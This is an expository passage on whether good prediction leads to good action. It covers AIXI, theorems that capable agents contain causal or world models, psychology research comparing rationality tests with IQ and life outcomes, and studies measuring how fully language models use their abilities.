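The formula also gives no points for skipped cases. If the first mechanic tossed a coin for every other car, her score would rise from 0.05 to about 0.53, although she would know no more than before. In a contest to forecast 1,514 Australian football matches, the best of the 1,071 human forecasters predicted 39% of the matches, with a validity of 0.64. Multiplying these gives 0.25, but Schurz and Hertwig list the forecaster's cognitive success as 0.554, which is the result if each skipped match earns half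 a point, about what a guess would earn on average. If skipped matches had earned nothing, someone who forecast more matches might have come first.

#### Four ways to reason from rough generalizations

Deductive logic has perfect validity, because true premises always lead to true conclusions. Outside mathematics its applicability is low, because most generalizations, such as "Birds can normally fly", have exceptions. In 2012 Schurz and Thorn compared four systems for reasoning from such statements.

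Suppose 95% of birds can fly and 95% have wings. System O allows only trivial conclusions, such as that birds that are male or not male can fly. System P also allows the conclusion that winged birds can fly, and gives it a probability of 90% by adding up the premises' uncertainties of 5% each. System Z treats properties the premises don't mention as irrelevant, so it allows the conclusion that 95% of male birds can fly. System QC treats the premises as if they had no exceptions, so it also allows the conclusion that things that can't fly are not birds. This last step is risky because most of the things that can't fly may be birds, as in an aviary that contains 100 birds, five of them flightless, and one keeper.

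Schurz and Thorn had a computer generate worlds with four yes-or-no properties and random probabilities for their combinations. In each world, the systems started from four randomly chosen conditionals, such as "If something has property A, it normally has property B", each with a probability of at least 70%. The systems then had to derive as many of the other 460 conditionals about these properties as possible and predict their probabilities. The score measured how much more accurate a prediction was than a guess.

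| System | Applicability | Ecological validity | Cognitive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| O | 1.0% | 0.92 | 0.009 |
| P | 1.4% | 0.82 | 0.011 |
| Z | 10.5% | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| QC | 22.9% | 0.08 | 0.018 |

O and P were accurate but reached only five or six conclusions per world. QC reached more than 100, but they were hardly better than guesses. Z had the best balance between accuracy and number of conclusions, and also came first under three other scoring methods. In a later study, Thorn and Schurz found that Z was best except in worlds with low entropy, where the probabilities are concentrated on a few combinations.

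The simulated worlds were random, and Schurz and Hertwig say nobody had yet tested the four systems in natural ones. The simulation also counted all 460 conditionals equally, although a person usually needs only a few. It shows how the systems compare as predictors, but nobody acted on the conclusions, so it doesn't show whether better predictors get more of what they want.

### A predictor and a chooser

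Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI shows how prediction could produce success in action. It consists of a predictor and a chooser.

The predictor is Solomonoff's, with the same weights, except that each program now takes the agent's actions as input and produces observations and rewards. The chooser then works out the value of each possible action:

value of an action = Σ P(observation, reward) × (reward + value of the best next action)

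The sum covers everything that might happen next. The predictor supplies the probabilities, P, and the chooser uses them to calculate the value of each action, working backwards from the last round that counts. The agent takes the action with the highest value, sees what happens and repeats the calculation.

Suppose only two programs fit the history, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The predictor gives the shorter program four times the weight of the longer one, so their probabilities are 80% and 20%. Under both programs, lever A gives a reward of 0.5 every time. Lever B always gives 0 under the shorter program and always gives 1 under the longer one. If one round remains, the expected reward is 0.5 for A and 0.2 for B, so the agent pulls A.

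If *m* rounds remain, the agent could pull B once, then stay with it if it pays and switch to A if it doesn't. This plan is worth 0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.5(*m* − 1), or 0.6*m* − 0.4. Always pulling A is worth 0.5*m*, so the agent tries B first when more than four rounds remain. The predictions are the same whether one round remains or ten, but the best action is different, so an agent needs a way to choose actions as well as a way to make predictions.

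The predictor also has to predict the results of actions that the agent never takes. Someone who watched a player pull only lever A could forecast every payment perfectly and still know nothing about lever B. To choose between the levers, the player needs to know what would happen if she pulled B.

AIXI shows that an agent with unlimited computing power could act well by predicting and then choosing, though it needs sensible starting weights, since a bad reference machine can leave it with almost no reward. But other successful agents might work differently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that agents can behave intelligently by reacting to it without representing it internally. To settle whether success requires prediction, we need an argument that starts from an agent's performance and assumes nothing about its design.

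### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby made such an argument in their 1970 paper *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator responds to the state of a system in order to control the outcome. They counted a regulator as good if it made the outcome as predictable as possible, and they showed that, under certain assumptions, the best regulator can respond to each state in one fixed way. A thermostat responds this way if it always turns the heating on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. Conant and Ashby called this correspondence between states and responses a model.

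The theorem is weaker than its title suggests. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the fixed responses could be trivial, a criticism John Wentworth made in 2021. If a cellar stays at 12 degrees all year without heating, a thermostat that is always off regulates it perfectly and responds to every state in the same way. By Conant and Ashby's standard the thermostat is a model of the cellar, but it contains no information about the cellar and would be useless in a room that needed heating. A stronger theorem would have to require success in circumstances where a single response isn't enough.

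### Adapting to changed environments

Richens and Everitt considered an agent that does well even after its environment changes. They proved that its choices must contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. A causal model specifies which variables directly affect which others, and how likely each value of a variable is given the values of its causes.

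A causal model contains more than correlations. Suppose cars with old timing belts break down more often. The old belts may cause the breakdowns, or careless owners may neglect both the belt and the rest of the car. If a dealer starts fitting new belts to every car, breakdowns will become rarer in the first case but not in the second. Someone who knows only the correlation can't tell which will happen.

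#### Reading a causal model from choices

Suppose a buyer can pay $500 for insurance that pays her $2,000 if her car breaks down within a year. It is worth buying if the chance of a breakdown is above 25%. She always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. A tester wants to work out a causal model from her choices.

The tester tells her that someone has either fitted an old belt to the car, with probability *p*, or made the car unable to break down. If fitting an old belt leads to a breakdown with probability θ, the cover gains her 2,000*p*θ − 500 dollars on average. She will start buying it when *p* reaches 0.25/θ. If she starts buying it at *p* = 0.625, θ must be 0.4.

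The tester then asks about new belts. If they make a breakdown less than 25% likely, she will refuse the cover however high *p* is in this kind of mixture. So the tester instead says that someone has fitted a new belt with probability *p*, and has otherwise made the car certain to break down. If she stops buying cover when *p* rises above 5/6, the chance of a breakdown with a new belt is 10%. Without asking her for any probabilities, the tester has learned that changing the belt cuts the risk from 40% to 10%, so the belt affects breakdowns. If careless owners explained the whole correlation, the two figures would be the same.

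Richens and Everitt's proof works similarly. They mix different changes to the environment, find the proportions at which the best choice switches, and solve for the unknown probabilities. By repeating this, they recover the causal relations between all the variables that affect the payoff, including variables the agent can't observe.

#### What the causal theorem assumes

The theorem requires several conditions:

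- The agent's decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its payoff. Buying cover meets this condition as long as it doesn't make the owner drive less carefully.
- The best decision depends on how likely the different states of the environment are.
- The agent knows what has changed.
- It has low regret after every change in a very large set. The set includes fixing any variable at some value, shifting it or reversing it, and random mixtures of such changes.

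If the agent has no regret, its choices determine the causal model exactly in almost all environments. The exceptions are finely tuned, such as environments where a variable affects how much the outcomes vary but not their average. If the agent has a little regret, the errors in the recovered probabilities are at most roughly proportional to the regret, and the recovered model may leave out weak causal links.

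They also proved a converse, that an approximately correct causal model gives enough information to find decisions with low regret for any goal that depends on the same variables. So under these conditions, the information in a causal model is both necessary and sufficient for an agent to adapt well.

Assuming the agent knows about the change makes the result stronger, because an agent that adapts without being told must have at least as much information. The range of changes is a more serious restriction. In Richens and Everitt's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have already had a certain treatment. To keep making good decisions after any such move, she has to know how treatments affect diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. But if she only moved between three wards, she could memorize a separate set of rules for each. Richens and Everitt expect that coping with fewer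 changes would still require some causal knowledge, though less.

### Pursuing many goals in one environment

Richens and Everitt's theorem doesn't apply when an agent's actions change the situation it faces next, as in driving or chess. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem for this kind of environment. In this theorem, the environment stays the same and the goals vary.

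They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent always sees which state it is in, can reach any state from any other, and has at least two possible actions. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and these probabilities never change. A complete list of these probabilities would be a complete world model, since anyone who had it could simulate the results of any plan.

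Richens and colleagues define a goal as a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. They call an agent competent up to depth *n* if, for every goal of that depth or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. With δ = 0.1, for example, the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as an ideal agent would.

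#### Reading a world model from choices

Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with some unknown probability, and the door closes again each time. A tester lets the robot choose between two goals for ten presses of the button, either having the door open at most *r* times or having it open more than *r* times. The tester designs the task so that the robot's action reveals which goal it is pursuing.

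An ideal robot chooses the goal it is more likely to achieve. If each press has a 30% chance of opening the door, the chance that it opens at most twice in ten presses is 38%, and the chance that it opens at most three times is 65%. So the robot chooses "more than *r*" openings when *r* is 2 and "at most *r*" when *r* is 3. From this switch, the tester can work out that the chance of the door opening on each press is between about 26% and 36%. With 100 presses, the robot switches at *r* = 30, which narrows the range to 29.6% to 30.6%.

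The tester can repeat this for every state, action and possible result until the world model is complete. If the agent isn't ideal, it may switch slightly too early or too late, so the estimates are less exact. Richens and colleagues prove that, if the true probability is *P*, the error is at most:

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For *P* = 0.3, *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1, this limit is about 0.07. An agent that is a tenth as successful as an ideal one (δ = 0.9) has the same limit if it maintains that level on goals nine times as deep. So even an agent that often fails must have a good world model if its success rate on very long tasks is a reasonable fraction of the best possible. The limit is less informative for rare events. If *P* is 0.001, with *n* = 101 and δ = 0.1 as before, the limit allows an error of about 0.005, five times the probability. An agent can therefore be competent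 in this sense without knowing much about rare events.

#### Agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on different amounts of experience. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met their definition of competence and the theorem did not apply to them. The procedure still recovered world models with a low average error. The error was smaller for agents that did well on average at deeper goals, and fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the depth of those goals. This suggests that the definition is stricter than it needs to be, though the test was very small and covered only one environment.

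#### What it means to contain a model

An agent contains a world model, in this sense, if someone who knew how it would act for each goal could work out the probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that the agent consults the model or uses it to plan. A huge table listing an action for every goal and history would also count as containing a world model. The result is therefore compatible with Brooks's view that an agent can act without consulting an internal representation. But it implies that an agent can't become good at many long tasks without acquiring the information in a world model.

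The theorem also differs from older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's. Savage showed that if someone's choices are consistent enough, we can describe her as maximizing expected utility according to some beliefs. Those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues note that we may even be able to attribute beliefs and desires to an agent that acts at random. They can recover the true probabilities in their theorem because they assume that the agent succeeds.

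Adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in an old one. Suppose a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer always change together. To reach any goal in that room, an agent needs to know only how its actions affect both. If someone might tamper with the thermometer, the agent also needs to know that the temperature causes the reading and not the reverse.

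### Narrow and short-sighted agents

Neither theorem applies to an agent with one simple task. An ordinary thermostat keeps a house comfortable without information about how fast the house loses heat. A controller that had to bring any room to any temperature by any deadline, as cheaply as possible, would need that information.

A rough calculation shows how little information one goal can require. In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, a rule that gives one action for each state contains at most 20 × log₂ 5, or about 46 bits. A full world model contains 1,900 separate probabilities (20 × 5 × 19), so even a rule that is perfect for its goal can contain only a small part of the model.

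Having many goals isn't enough either, if the agent can achieve each one in a single step. Suppose a button opens a door 60% of the time and a lever opens it 50% of the time. An agent that wants the door open at the next moment needs to know only that the button is better. It would make the same choice if the probabilities were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent with only one-step goals, even an ideal one, need not narrow down the individual probabilities at all. The probabilities themselves matter when the agent has to compare sequences of steps, because it then has to weigh several likely steps against one unlikely one.

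The 2025 theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state of its environment. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents related theorems on robust decision-making under uncertainty.

### Why performance and prediction remain different quantities

Even where success requires a model, an agent with better predictions need not perform better. Suppose a car has a 26% chance of breaking down, and breakdown cover costs $500 and pays $2,000. One buyer thinks the chance is 24% and refuses the cover. Another thinks it is 90% and buys it. The second buyer's forecast is much worse, with an expected loss of 2.50 bits against 0.83 under the logarithmic scoring rule, but she ends up $20 better off on average.

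The second buyer's advantage disappears if the price varies. If every price from $0 to $2,000 is equally likely, the first buyer makes a mistake only when the cover costs between $480 and $520, and she loses an average of 40 cents per offer. The second overpays whenever it costs between $520 and $1,800, and she loses an average of about $410 per offer. In general, a buyer who acts on her forecast loses an average of $1,000 × (forecast − true probability)² per offer. Over this range of prices, ranking buyers by their average loss is therefore the same as ranking them by squared error, a proper scoring rule.

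This is the best case for treating performance and predictive capacity as a single quantity, but it depends on how the prices are weighted. If nearly all cover costs about $500, it matters a great deal whether a forecast is above or below 25%, but hardly matters by how much. If very cheap and very expensive cover are common enough, in the right proportions, the average loss matches the logarithmic rule instead. The two rules can rank the same forecasters differently, so which forecaster does better in practice can depend on the prices they face.

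The calculation also assumes that both buyers act correctly on their forecasts. The theorems don't guarantee this, because they show how much an agent must know if it succeeds, not how well it will use that knowledge. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with an accurate world model could still fail at its goals because it plans badly. Such an agent would not count as competent, and their procedure might fail to recover what it knows.

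## When good predictors choose badly

Someone who knows what will follow from each of her actions can still choose the wrong one. Suppose the chance of rain is 70%, getting soaked lowers a person's utility by 10, and carrying an umbrella lowers it by 1. Going out without the umbrella then lowers utility by 7 on average, so a man who correctly forecasts a 70% chance of rain and leaves his umbrella at home has chosen badly. His neighbour thinks the chance is only 20%. Her forecast is worse, but an umbrella is worth carrying whenever the chance of rain is above 10%, so she takes hers and loses only 1.

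Suppose a person loses 1 point for each day they carry an umbrella and 10 for each rainy day they go without one. If it rains on 30 days out of 100, a perfect forecaster who carries an umbrella only on those days loses 30 points. Someone who carries one every day without looking at a forecast loses 100, and a perfect forecaster who never carries one loses 300. Perfect forecasts can therefore save a person with a sensible habit at most 70 points, while a perfect forecaster who doesn't use them can lose 270 more than one who does. Under Chen's definition of intelligence, which requires people to benefit from their predictions, the forecaster who never carries an umbrella would rate lower.

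Accuracy also does little good when little depends on the prediction. Forecaster A predicts the weather correctly on 95 days out of 100, and forecaster B on 80. Only ten of the days matter, perhaps because those are the days when a farmer has hay lying in the field. A is wrong on five of those ten days, and B is right on all of them. If each correct forecast on an important day is worth 10 and forecasts on other days are worth nothing, A gets 50 and B gets 100, although both act on everything they predict. A is right on 20 more of the ordinary days than B, so she would get a higher total only if each correct forecast on those days were worth more than 2.5.

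A may have had no way to know which days mattered, in which case she was just badly suited to the job. But if she could have spent an extra hour on the important forecasts and instead spent it on the others, she made a poor choice about what to predict.

Both cases are easy to invent. Psychologists have tried to find out how often real people fail to use abilities they have, mostly by comparing scores on IQ tests with scores on tests of rational thinking.

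### Stanovich's distinction

Keith Stanovich, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, thinks we wrongly assume that intelligence and rationality go together, and are then surprised when clever people do foolish things. He uses "intelligence" to mean what IQ tests measure, and "rationality" to cover both instrumental and epistemic rationality. In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, he says he coined the word "dysrationalia", by analogy with "dyslexia", for the inability to think and behave rationally despite adequate intelligence.

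He describes two causes. One is that people are "cognitive misers", who avoid mental effort even when it would give them a better answer. He illustrates this with a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. But more than 80% of people say they can't tell, because they don't know whether Anne is married.

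Most people can work through both possibilities when someone tells them to, or when "cannot be determined" is not among the answers. Otherwise few do, and people with high IQs are only slightly more likely to.

The other cause is a lack of what the cognitive scientist David Perkins called "mindware", meaning the rules and knowledge that good reasoning requires. Suppose 200 of 275 treated patients improved (73%), as did 50 of 65 untreated patients (77%). Given only these counts, most people conclude that the treatment works, even though the untreated patients improved at a higher rate. A clever person can make this mistake because she never learned to look at the untreated group. Unlike the cognitive miser, she may not do better by trying harder, but a short lesson might help her.

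### Biases and cognitive ability

The distinction is useful in practice because IQ tests don't reliably identify the people who make such mistakes. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, report seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included the conjunction effect (the mistake about Bill the jazz player), framing effects (choosing differently when the same options are worded differently) and the sunk-cost effect (continuing with a bad investment because of what one has already spent).

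Another was "myside" bias, the tendency to judge a question from one's own side. Stanovich and West told a group of Americans that a German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78% of them wanted the United States to ban its sale. They told another group the same thing about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51% thought Germany should ban its sale. The more intelligent participants were no less biased. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) report the same, or nearly the same, result across a wide variety of tests of myside bias.

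Each person in these studies read about only one of the cars, so nobody gave inconsistent answers, and the bias appears only when the experimenter compares the groups. *What intelligence tests miss* (Stanovich and West, 2014) reports that many of the classic biases are largely independent of intelligence in studies with this design. When people see both versions of a problem, the comparison is a hint, and more intelligent people may be better at taking it. The studies therefore show that intelligence doesn't make people look for a comparison that nobody has pointed out, but they leave open whether it helps once people see both versions.

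In a further experiment in the 2008 paper, more able people did avoid some biases. One was probability matching, a clear case of using a good forecast badly. Imagine a light that is red 70% of the time and green 30% of the time, in random order. Someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time. Many people learn these frequencies correctly but guess red about 70% of the time and green about 30%, so they are right only about 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

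Stanovich and West put the usual correlation between intelligence and performance on a single task of probabilistic or scientific reasoning at 0.20 to 0.35. Most of this research used university students, and Stanovich cautions in Orbiter's *Why Do Smart People Do Dumb Things?* that students differ less in ability than people in general, which lowers correlations. A correlation of 0.5 in the whole population would be only about 0.33 in a group whose abilities vary 60% as much. But a narrow range of ability can't reduce a strong correlation to zero, so it doesn't explain the results for myside bias.

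### A test with 20 parts

In 2014 Stanovich and West argued that psychologists should measure a "rationality quotient" as they measure IQ. Two years later, they and Maggie Toplak published the book *The Rationality Quotient*, which presents a prototype test, the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, or CART (Visser, 2016, *Interview with Keith Stanovich*). Some of the test's 20 subtests measure whether people resist a tempting first answer, and others measure whether they understand probability or scientific evidence.

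Given all the emphasis on what IQ tests leave out, Ritchie (2017) was surprised, in his review of the book, that the total CART score had a correlation of 0.695 with a short test of analogies, antonyms and a word checklist. The two scores therefore share about 48% of their variation (0.695 squared). Ritchie expects the correlation would have been even higher with a fuller IQ test.

How can single tasks have correlations of 0.2 to 0.35 with intelligence when the whole battery has one of nearly 0.7? The main reason is that a person's result on one task depends heavily on chance and on the details of that task, and much of this cancels out when we add up many results. Suppose 20 tasks each correlate 0.3 with cognitive ability and 0.15 with one another. The correlation between ability and the total score is then:

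(20 × 0.3) / √(20 + 20 × 19 × 0.15) ≈ 0.68

The same thing happened on a smaller scale in an early experiment by Stanovich and West with about 530 students. Avoiding outcome bias correlated only 0.17 with scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test. The highest correlation for any of the seven tasks was 0.41, while the total score across all seven correlated 0.55 with the SAT.

Stanovich is right that a high IQ is poor protection against any particular mistake, and Ritchie is right that people with high IQs make fewer mistakes overall. A hospital that wants its doctors to stop misreading one kind of test result therefore shouldn't rely on their intelligence. But a tester who wants to know how someone reasons across many circumstances could learn a lot from that person's IQ.

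### Decision-making competence and life outcomes

None of these correlations shows whether people with high rationality scores get more of what they want. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) tried to find out. They developed a set of tasks, the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC), and gave it to adults from varied backgrounds.

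One task concerns sunk costs. You have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when you see the same ring for $90 in another shop. You can't get your $100 back. Would you keep paying at the first shop or switch? Switching saves $10, so a firmer preference for switching earns a higher score. In another task, people apply a stated rule to a table of products, for example by finding the DVD player with the highest average rating. The other tasks concern framing, confidence, the consistency of probability judgements, and knowledge of what peers consider acceptable. The researchers dropped a seventh task because it was unreliable.

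They also wrote the Decision Outcome Inventory to measure how people's decisions had turned out. It lists 41 bad outcomes, from sunburn blisters to bankruptcy. Participants said which had happened to them in the past ten years. For most items, they first said whether the outcome had been possible, since someone who has never flown can't have missed a flight. The score is based on the percentage of possible bad outcomes that a person avoided.

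According to UBC Sauder's *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, a summary of the battery, A-DMC scores correlated 0.61 with Raven's Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete visual patterns, and 0.50 with a reading comprehension test. They correlated 0.29 with good results on the outcome inventory, which amounts to about 8% of the variation.

A figure as low as eight per cent is not surprising, because people's lives depend on a great deal besides their decisions, even averaged over ten years and dozens of possible misfortunes. Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2015), in *Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence*, looked at the 41 outcomes separately, using data from 360 adults in Pittsburgh aged 18 to 88. People with higher scores reported 33 of them less often. They were less likely, for instance, to have lost a home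 to foreclosure, quit a job after a week or got five speeding tickets. But they were more likely to have had over $5,000 of credit card debt and to have got lost while driving.

Poverty is an alternative explanation. People with low A-DMC scores tended to be poorer, and someone who can't pay the rent may face eviction however well she decides. When the researchers controlled for age and socio-economic status, most of the associations weakened. The overall relation between competence and outcomes remained, although age had a stronger effect.

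The inventory has other limitations that its designers acknowledge. It relies on what people are willing to admit, and it lists no good outcomes. It also counts some outcomes as failures that may not be, such as divorce, which can be the best way out of a bad marriage. Someone who avoids risks, never flies and never borrows money will do well on the inventory even if she has given up things she badly wanted.

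### Separating rationality from general intelligence

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, asked whether rationality and intelligence are different abilities or the same one. They gave 331 people aged 18 to 35 from Atlanta ten tests of cognitive ability and four of rationality. The rationality tests covered the conjunction fallacy, two ways of neglecting base rates (how common something is) and Wason's selection task, in which people decide which cards to turn over to check a rule.

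Any one test measures an ability imperfectly, and its errors make correlations look weaker than they are. Burgoyne and colleagues therefore used latent variables, which are statistical estimates of what several tests have in common. Errors on different tests are mostly unrelated, so they largely drop out of these estimates. The latent variables for general intelligence and rationality correlated at 0.54, and a model that forced the correlation to be 1 fitted the data significantly worse. The rationality tests also still had something in common after the researchers accounted for general intelligence.

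The result is less clear-cut than it sounds because Burgoyne and colleagues had to leave out one of the four rationality tests. In that test, participants were told how common a condition is and how accurate a medical test for it is, and then estimated the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition. People who did better on everything else did worse on this. In one problem the right answer is 67%, and a common mistake is to give the test's accuracy, 99.5%, which is further off than a guess of 50% from someone who understood nothing. Scoring answers by their distance from the right one may not fully explain the pattern, though, because other scoring methods also produced it. Burgoyne and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern can count as evidence against a single ability behind all rationality tests.

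The remaining factor mainly reflected probabilistic reasoning. It accounted for 74% of the variation in scores on the conjunction fallacy but only 11% on the selection task, which was so hard that people solved fewer than one problem in ten on average. The correlation with intelligence might be quite different with other tests.

The study also suggests why some people don't use what they know. It measured attention control, the ability to hold back an automatic response, such as looking at a flashing light. People with better attention control tended to have higher rationality scores (a correlation of 0.49). Adjusting for attention control reduced the correlation between rationality and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, from 0.56 to 0.32. Many rationality problems have a tempting wrong answer, which people have to resist before their reasoning ability can help.

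We can use these correlations to estimate what proportion of people with above-average ability have below-average rationality. If both scores follow a bell curve and their correlation is *r*, the proportion is ½ − arcsin(*r*)/π.

| Rationality measure | Correlation with ability | Above-average ability but below-average rationality |
|---|---|---|
| Single reasoning tasks (Stanovich and West) | 0.20 to 0.35 | 39% to 44% |
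| Latent variable (Burgoyne and colleagues) | 0.54 | 32% |
| A-DMC | 0.61 | 29% |
| CART | 0.695 | 26% |

If the two were unrelated, the figure would be 50%. So people like those Stanovich describes are common even by the measures that overlap most with IQ, although many of them will be only slightly above average on one and slightly below average on the other.

### Do rationality scores add anything?

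A separate rationality score is useful only if it provides information that an IQ score can't. Ritchie complains that the creators of the CART said they were not concerned with this question. He thinks they risk the "jangle fallacy", assuming that two tests measure different things because they have different names. A twin study by the psychologist Timothy Bates supports his suspicion. *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the results suggest irrationality might simply be another way of measuring lower intelligence.

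The best evidence on the other side comes from the A-DMC. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) report in *Decision-Making Competence* that scores on the battery still correlate with life outcomes after controlling for Raven's Matrices scores, reading test scores, socio-economic status and demographic characteristics. They think motivation, emotional control and experience also contribute. For example, older adults are worse than younger ones at applying decision rules but better at ignoring sunk costs, even though fluid intelligence declines with age.

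Competence also seems to last. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) compared the scores of 146 people at ages 19 and 30. The two sets of scores were correlated even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability.

Holding a test score constant doesn't hold intelligence constant, however. Suppose *g* has a correlation of 0.8 with Raven's Matrices, 0.75 with a competence test and 0.39 with good life outcomes, and that nothing else connects these three. The competence test will then correlate 0.6 with Raven's and 0.29 with outcomes, almost exactly as the A-DMC does. If we hold Raven's scores constant, a correlation of 0.14 between competence and outcomes will remain, even though the competence test predicts outcomes only through *g*. This is because Raven's measures *g* imperfectly, and the competence test picks up some of the variation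 in *g* that Raven's misses.

The A-DMC researchers reduced this problem by also controlling for reading comprehension, but they can't have removed it entirely. Latent variables deal with it better. Burgoyne and colleagues used them but did not analyze life outcomes. A more convincing study would estimate intelligence as a latent variable from many tests, then check whether rationality still predicts life outcomes.

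The Cognitive Reflection Test provides further evidence. Its best-known question asks how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In *The Cognitive Reflection Test as a predictor of performance on heuristics-and-biases tasks*, Toplak, West and Stanovich found that scores on this test helped to predict performance on other reasoning problems even after they had allowed for intelligence and similar measures. This suggests that the willingness to check one's first answer differs from the ability to find a better one. But the other problems were also set by psychologists, and solving them is very different from succeeding in life.

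Rationality tests share roughly 30% to 50% of their variation with measures of intelligence, and some of the rest is consistent across tests and decades, so they aren't just IQ tests under another name. They may still add little to what we can learn about people's lives from IQ scores. A correlation of 0.29 before any adjustment doesn't leave room for them to add very much, at least for the misfortunes on this list.

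### What the tests leave out

This research doesn't directly compare good predictors with good choosers. IQ tests don't measure predictive capacity as such. They come closest with number series, where people work out which number comes next, much as Solomonoff's predictor would. But each series has one accepted answer, and people don't have to state their confidence, look for more information or revise a forecast when they get new evidence. So someone with a high IQ who makes a bad decision may have predicted badly too. For example, a doctor who ignores the base rate of a disease has a false expectation about her patient. If she then orders needless surgery, her decision may be sensible given what she believes.

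Most rationality tests score whether people conform to a norm (rationality2) rather than whether they achieve their goals (rationality1). Parker and colleagues define decision-making competence as the ability to follow normative principles. In one A-DMC task, people estimate their chance of having a car accident in the next year and, separately, their chance of having none. A driver who answers 60% and 40% is consistent, while one who answers 5% and 90% is not, because her answers don't add up to 100%. But if both drivers' true chance of an accident is 6%, the second driver's answers are much closer to the truth, and she will make better decisions about insurance.

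In some tasks, following the norm also serves the person's goal. Someone who wants the ring and would like to keep her money does better by switching shops. In other tasks, the answers have to match something outside the test. For example, estimating how many of your peers think stealing is sometimes acceptable is a kind of prediction. A total score combines all these tasks, so it can't show which of them makes someone's life go better.

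#### Intelligence and forecasting accuracy

Forecasting tournaments measure prediction more directly. The largest such study comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), Barbara Mellers and colleagues analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 participants made about 199 events over two years. Participants gave probabilities, which the researchers scored by squared error.

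More intelligent participants were more accurate, but the correlation between accuracy and scores on Raven's Matrices was only about 0.23. By the formula above, that would put 43% of the participants with above-average Raven's scores below average in accuracy. Political knowledge, open-mindedness, training in probability and frequent updates to forecasts also helped. The correlation would probably be higher in the general population, because the participants were more intelligent than average, but an IQ score would still be a poor substitute for a record of someone's forecasts.

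We can't tell from the tournament how well the forecasters would have acted on their predictions, because they only had to forecast. We can't work it out by combining separate studies either. If intelligence has a correlation of 0.23 with forecasting accuracy and, say, 0.3 with good life outcomes, the correlation between accuracy and outcomes could be anything from −0.86 to nearly 1. To find it, researchers would have to record the same people's forecasts, the choices based on those forecasts, and the results.

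### Measuring ability and use in the same agent

This is hard to arrange with people but easier with language models, because a researcher can run them on the same task as often as needed. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a given goal. They set the models tasks in a simulated world of blocks and used separate subtasks to estimate the abilities each task required. They then compared a model's result on the whole task with the result it should have achieved if it had used those abilities fully.

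Suppose a model measures blocks carefully when measuring is its only task, but takes one hasty measurement when the aim is to build a tall tower. Its tower is then poor because it didn't use an ability it has. Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most did not fully use their abilities. The shortfall was fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts meant to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

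Thomas Schmied and colleagues studied a narrower gap in *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025). In their game, a player repeatedly chooses among several buttons with unknown average payoffs, so she sometimes has to try one she knows little about. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models to apply a standard rule for making these choices, which adds a bonus to each button's average payoff so far, with larger bonuses for buttons the player has tried less often.

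The largest Gemma 2 model worked out the rule correctly in 87% of its written reasoning. But when its reasoning was correct, it followed the rule only 21% of the time and chose the button with the best payoff so far 58% of the time. Further training that rewarded the models for the results of their choices made them explore more and narrowed the gap between their reasoning and their choices.

Gemma 2 dates from 2024, and Everitt and colleagues tested models available by early 2025. Developers have since released far more capable models, so we can't use these percentages to estimate the gap in current ones. The method is still useful because it can distinguish an agent that doesn't know what to do from one that knows but does something else, whereas a single score for the whole task would be equally low for both.
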